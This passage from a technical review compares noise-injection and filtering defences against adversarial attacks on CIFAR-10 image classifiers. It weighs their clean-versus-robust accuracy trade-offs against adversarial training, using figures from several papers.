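Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. One feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly informative. If there are 100 of these, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every mean to the other class's value, and the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so it gives up about five points of clean accuracy for its robustness. Their theorem shows that, with these numbers, any classifier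 with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Training with independent noise would make a network here rely more on the weak features, which the attacker can exploit. With σ = 1 on every feature, the sum of the weak features is still right 98.3% of the time, because the noise largely cancels over 100 features, while the strong feature alone is right only 80.7% of the time. Noise that shifted all the weak features together would have the opposite effect, which is an argument for shaped noise.

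### The trade-off in adversarial training

A defender who uses adversarial training can choose between clean and robust accuracy by changing the training budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 with five different ℓ∞ budgets and no noise. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, here at 8/255:

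| Training budget | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | 95.37% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% | 94.67% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% | 93.22% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% | 90.91% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% | 86.40% | 37.51% |

As the training budget grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. For ResNet-18, gaining the first 26.8 points of robust accuracy reduced clean accuracy by 6.6 points, or 0.25 points per point gained. Gaining the last 4.5 points reduced it by another 4.4, or almost one point per point gained. On the wider network, the corresponding losses per point gained were 0.14 and 0.75 points.

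The adversarially trained 18-layer network in the stochastic resonance tests had clean accuracy similar to that of Hou and Liu's networks, but its robust accuracy under the same attack was 44.1%, about 13 points higher. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, and overfitting during such long adversarial training may explain the gap. Their results are therefore more useful for showing how the loss of clean accuracy changes than for showing how much robustness adversarial training can achieve.

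The right training budget also depends on the attack. Against attacks of size 2/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 had 75.0% robust accuracy, while the one trained at 8/255 had 68.1%. The network trained at 8/255 was also seven points less accurate on clean images. Comparing a noise defence with a network trained for a much larger attack will therefore make the noise look better than it is.

Hou and Liu's own method is a single network that takes the expected perturbation budget as an extra input and rescales its features to match. On ResNet-18 they report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary adversarial training. But the network reaches 93.85% only when the budget input is set for no attack. When it is set for 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%. Under AutoAttack, the network's robust accuracy is 25.28%, six points below ordinary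 adversarial training. PGD and AutoAttack can therefore rank two defences differently even when neither uses noise.

Larger networks and more training data can improve clean and robust accuracy together. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) compares its defence with leading networks on RobustBench. The best listed network without noise or post-training changes is WRN-94-16, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. It trained for 10,000 epochs with 500 million synthetic images. The 2018 network by Madry and colleagues had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. A noise defence can therefore appear not to reduce clean accuracy if the noisy network is also larger or trained on more data.

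### Points lost per point gained

A simple way to compare trade-offs is to divide the clean accuracy lost by the robust accuracy gained:

price = (A₀ − A₁) / (R₁ − R₀).

In the ratio (A₀ − A₁)/(R₁ − R₀), A₀ and R₀ are the clean and robust accuracy of the network without noise, and A₁ and R₁ are those of the noisy network. A ratio of 0.5 means that the noise lowers clean accuracy by half a point for each point of robust accuracy it adds. Both networks need the same architecture, data and adversarial training, if any, and must face the same perturbation budget. The attack on the noisy network has to average over the noise, since a weaker attack makes R₁ too high and the ratio too low.

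An experiment by Stalder and colleagues shows how much the measured trade-off depends on the attack. They added Gaussian noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images in training and at test time, using a small convolutional network without adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.5%. Robust accuracy rose by 25.3 points under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack but by only 11.8 points under an attack that averaged over the noise. The network therefore lost 0.24 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained under the first attack, and 0.51 under the second.

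To judge whether it is a good trade to lose 0.51 points of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained, the defender has to compare this rate with that of adversarial training at the same level of robustness. In Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 results, adversarial training loses less clean accuracy per point over the first 27 points of robust accuracy and more over the last few.

Noise can trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy. In the re-test of PNI on ImageNet, noise on the layer outputs lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. A defender can make the same kind of trade by using smaller perturbations in adversarial training. In Hou and Liu's results, reducing the training perturbation budget from 4/255 to 2/255 lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 by 1.7 points per clean point gained on ResNet-18 and 2.6 on WRN-28-10. The datasets and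 attacks differ, but PNI's ratio falls between these two.

When the robust gain is small, the ratio of clean accuracy lost to robust accuracy gained is very uncertain. With 10,000 test images, the difference between two robust accuracies near 65% has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the networks make independent errors. Suppose a defence loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy and appears to gain 2.0 points of robust accuracy, a ratio of 0.65. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4 points, which would put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.2. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

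### Adding noise to adversarial training

Dziedzic and Krishnan combined RobustNet with adversarial training, using 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, they set σ = 0.1 at every noisy layer. Under PGD and C&W attacks adapted to the noise, the combination was more robust than adversarial training alone and, in most cases, than PNI with weight noise. They plot the results over a range of attack strengths, so we can't calculate a single figure for the clean accuracy lost in exchange for robustness.

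For C&W, they also compare the defences at equal perturbation size. This is fairer than using the same attack setting c, as the original tests of RSE did, because the same c can lead to different perturbation sizes. At c = 0.4, the average perturbation needed was 0.63 for RobustNet and 0.57 for the adversarially trained network. They chose the noise strengths by hand because learning them, as PNI does, usually made the noise too weak.

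Stalder and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the pixels rather than to internal features, then apply a bilateral filter many times. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels, giving more weight to those of similar colour, so it removes noise without blurring sharp edges. They use both steps in training and at test time. For the tests with adversarial training, they give the noise variance as 0.032, which would mean σ = 0.18.

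They argue that noise and filtering work against differently shaped regions of misleading inputs. Noise helps when these regions are thin, like the narrow pocket described earlier. Filtering pulls the image back towards natural images, which helps unless the misleading region comes very close to the original image.

Their test on the small network suggests that noise and filtering complement each other. Under the averaged attack, noise alone gained 11.8 points of robust accuracy, filtering alone gained 1.0 and the combination gained 18.7. The combination lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points, only slightly more than noise alone, so it lost 0.35 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. Filtering before adding the noise worked less well, losing 0.47 points for each point gained.

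They then added the same preprocessing to adversarially trained wide residual networks, and tested these with AutoAttack both with and without averaging over the noise:

| Network | Clean, no preprocessing | Robust, no preprocessing | Clean, with preprocessing | Ordinary AutoAttack | Averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 87.44% | 58.28% | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 88.96% | 61.60% | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
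| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 90.12% | 64.40% | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 93.04% | 71.41% | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

In the first three rows, the networks with and without preprocessing were trained with the same number of epochs and synthetic images. Under the averaged attack, the trade-off was 0.27 for WRN-28-4 and 0.13 for the shorter run of WRN-28-10. In the longer run of WRN-28-10, preprocessing raised both clean and robust accuracy. These are among the best trade-offs reported for defences that use noise, although each figure seems to come from a single training run.

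The last row is not a fair comparison, because the network with preprocessing used 50 million synthetic images, the other used 150 million, and the second set of results came from a different team. The same calculation would give 1.8 for this row. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of the loss of clean accuracy to the smaller dataset and slight differences in training.

They also report that their largest network beats the previous best without post-processing by 0.6 points under ordinary AutoAttack. Under the averaged attack, it scores 73.00%, below WRN-94-16's 73.71%, and its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower. However, it used a tenth as many synthetic images and less than a third as many epochs. The evidence is therefore stronger for a saving in training than for a new level of robustness.

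Even an attack that averages over the noise may overestimate robustness, because gradients through dozens of filter passes can also be misleading. On WRN-28-10 with 400 epochs, increasing the filter passes from 10 to 20 in training and from 50 to 80 at test time raised robust accuracy under averaged AutoAttack from 63.68% to 67.2%. The extra filtering could have removed more of the perturbation or made the gradients less useful to the attack.

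Stalder and colleagues suspect that misleading gradients explain part of their defence's advantage under ℓ2 attacks and larger perturbation budgets. They designed an attack that keeps the defence's filter but leaves out its noise, and much of the extra gain at larger budgets disappeared under it. At each attack's standard perturbation budget, preprocessing still raised robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points under this attack and three others, one of them an ℓ2 attack. The gain was smaller for larger networks, possibly because they learn similar filtering themselves.

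### Keeping noisy features close to their class

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, try to stop noise from mixing the classes. They add Gaussian noise to the input only during training, and control its effect on the features of the last hidden layer. There, the boundary between two classes is flat, so its distance from any feature vector is easy to calculate.

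They add these terms to the usual classification loss on clean images:

- A compactness term pulls each clean image's features to within a distance r of the centre of its class.
- A margin term moves each class centre to a distance of at least D from the boundaries with other classes.
- An alignment term pulls the features of each noisy image to within r of the same clean centre.

If all these terms reach zero, every training image is at least D − r from a boundary, with or without the noise it was trained on. If D is more than 2r, any two clean training images of the same class are also closer together than any two of different classes. This addresses the conflict Dapello and colleagues measured, because noisy and clean features can overlap while the classes stay apart. The network also has more freedom because the loss doesn't force each noisy image to match its own clean version.

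Fixing both r and D also prevents the network from satisfying the loss just by enlarging its features, because that would increase each class's spread along with its distance from the boundaries.

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues also use a second-order approximation to prove that keeping noisy and clean features close limits the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the features stay equally close when σ doubles, the bound on curvature falls to a quarter. As with RSE, this doesn't limit the slope of the loss, so an attacker can still follow it.

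They report high clean accuracy and better resistance to disturbances that were not in the training data, such as random occlusion and lower resolution. No attacker chooses these disturbances, so the gains can't be used as robust accuracy in the trade-off formula. The trade-off should be straightforward to measure, because the finished classifier adds no noise and standard attacks can use its exact gradients.

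### The cost of several forward passes

Voting over noisy runs also requires more computation from the defender. With uniform pixel noise, Dziedzic and Krishnan found that 16 runs were enough for a relatively strong defence. They argue that this is little computation compared with an attack. A PGD attack with 100 steps and 16 draws per step needs 1,600 forward and backward passes, while the defender needs only 16 forward passes. But the defender has to run them for every input, including the many that nobody has attacked.

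Feature noise can reduce the computation needed for repeated runs. If the noise enters at only one layer, the defender can compute the layers before it, h, once and repeat only the layers after it, g. When h accounts for a share s of the computation, T runs take as much computation as s + T(1 − s) ordinary passes. For 16 runs, that is 16 passes with pixel noise, 8.5 with noise halfway through the computation and 2.5 with noise after 90% of it. RSE and RobustNet don't benefit, because they add noise to the image as well as to the features.

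The defender could also use the extra computation for a larger network. Widening WRN-28-4 to WRN-28-10 multiplies the computation per image by about six, since the computation in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width. In the results of Stalder and colleagues with 400 epochs and no preprocessing, this raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and robust accuracy by 3.3. Voting over six noisy runs of the smaller network would have to improve on those gains to be worthwhile. Noise with filtering raised WRN-28-4 to 62.36% under averaged AutoAttack, slightly above the wider network's 61.60%, but with 2.6 points less clean accuracy.
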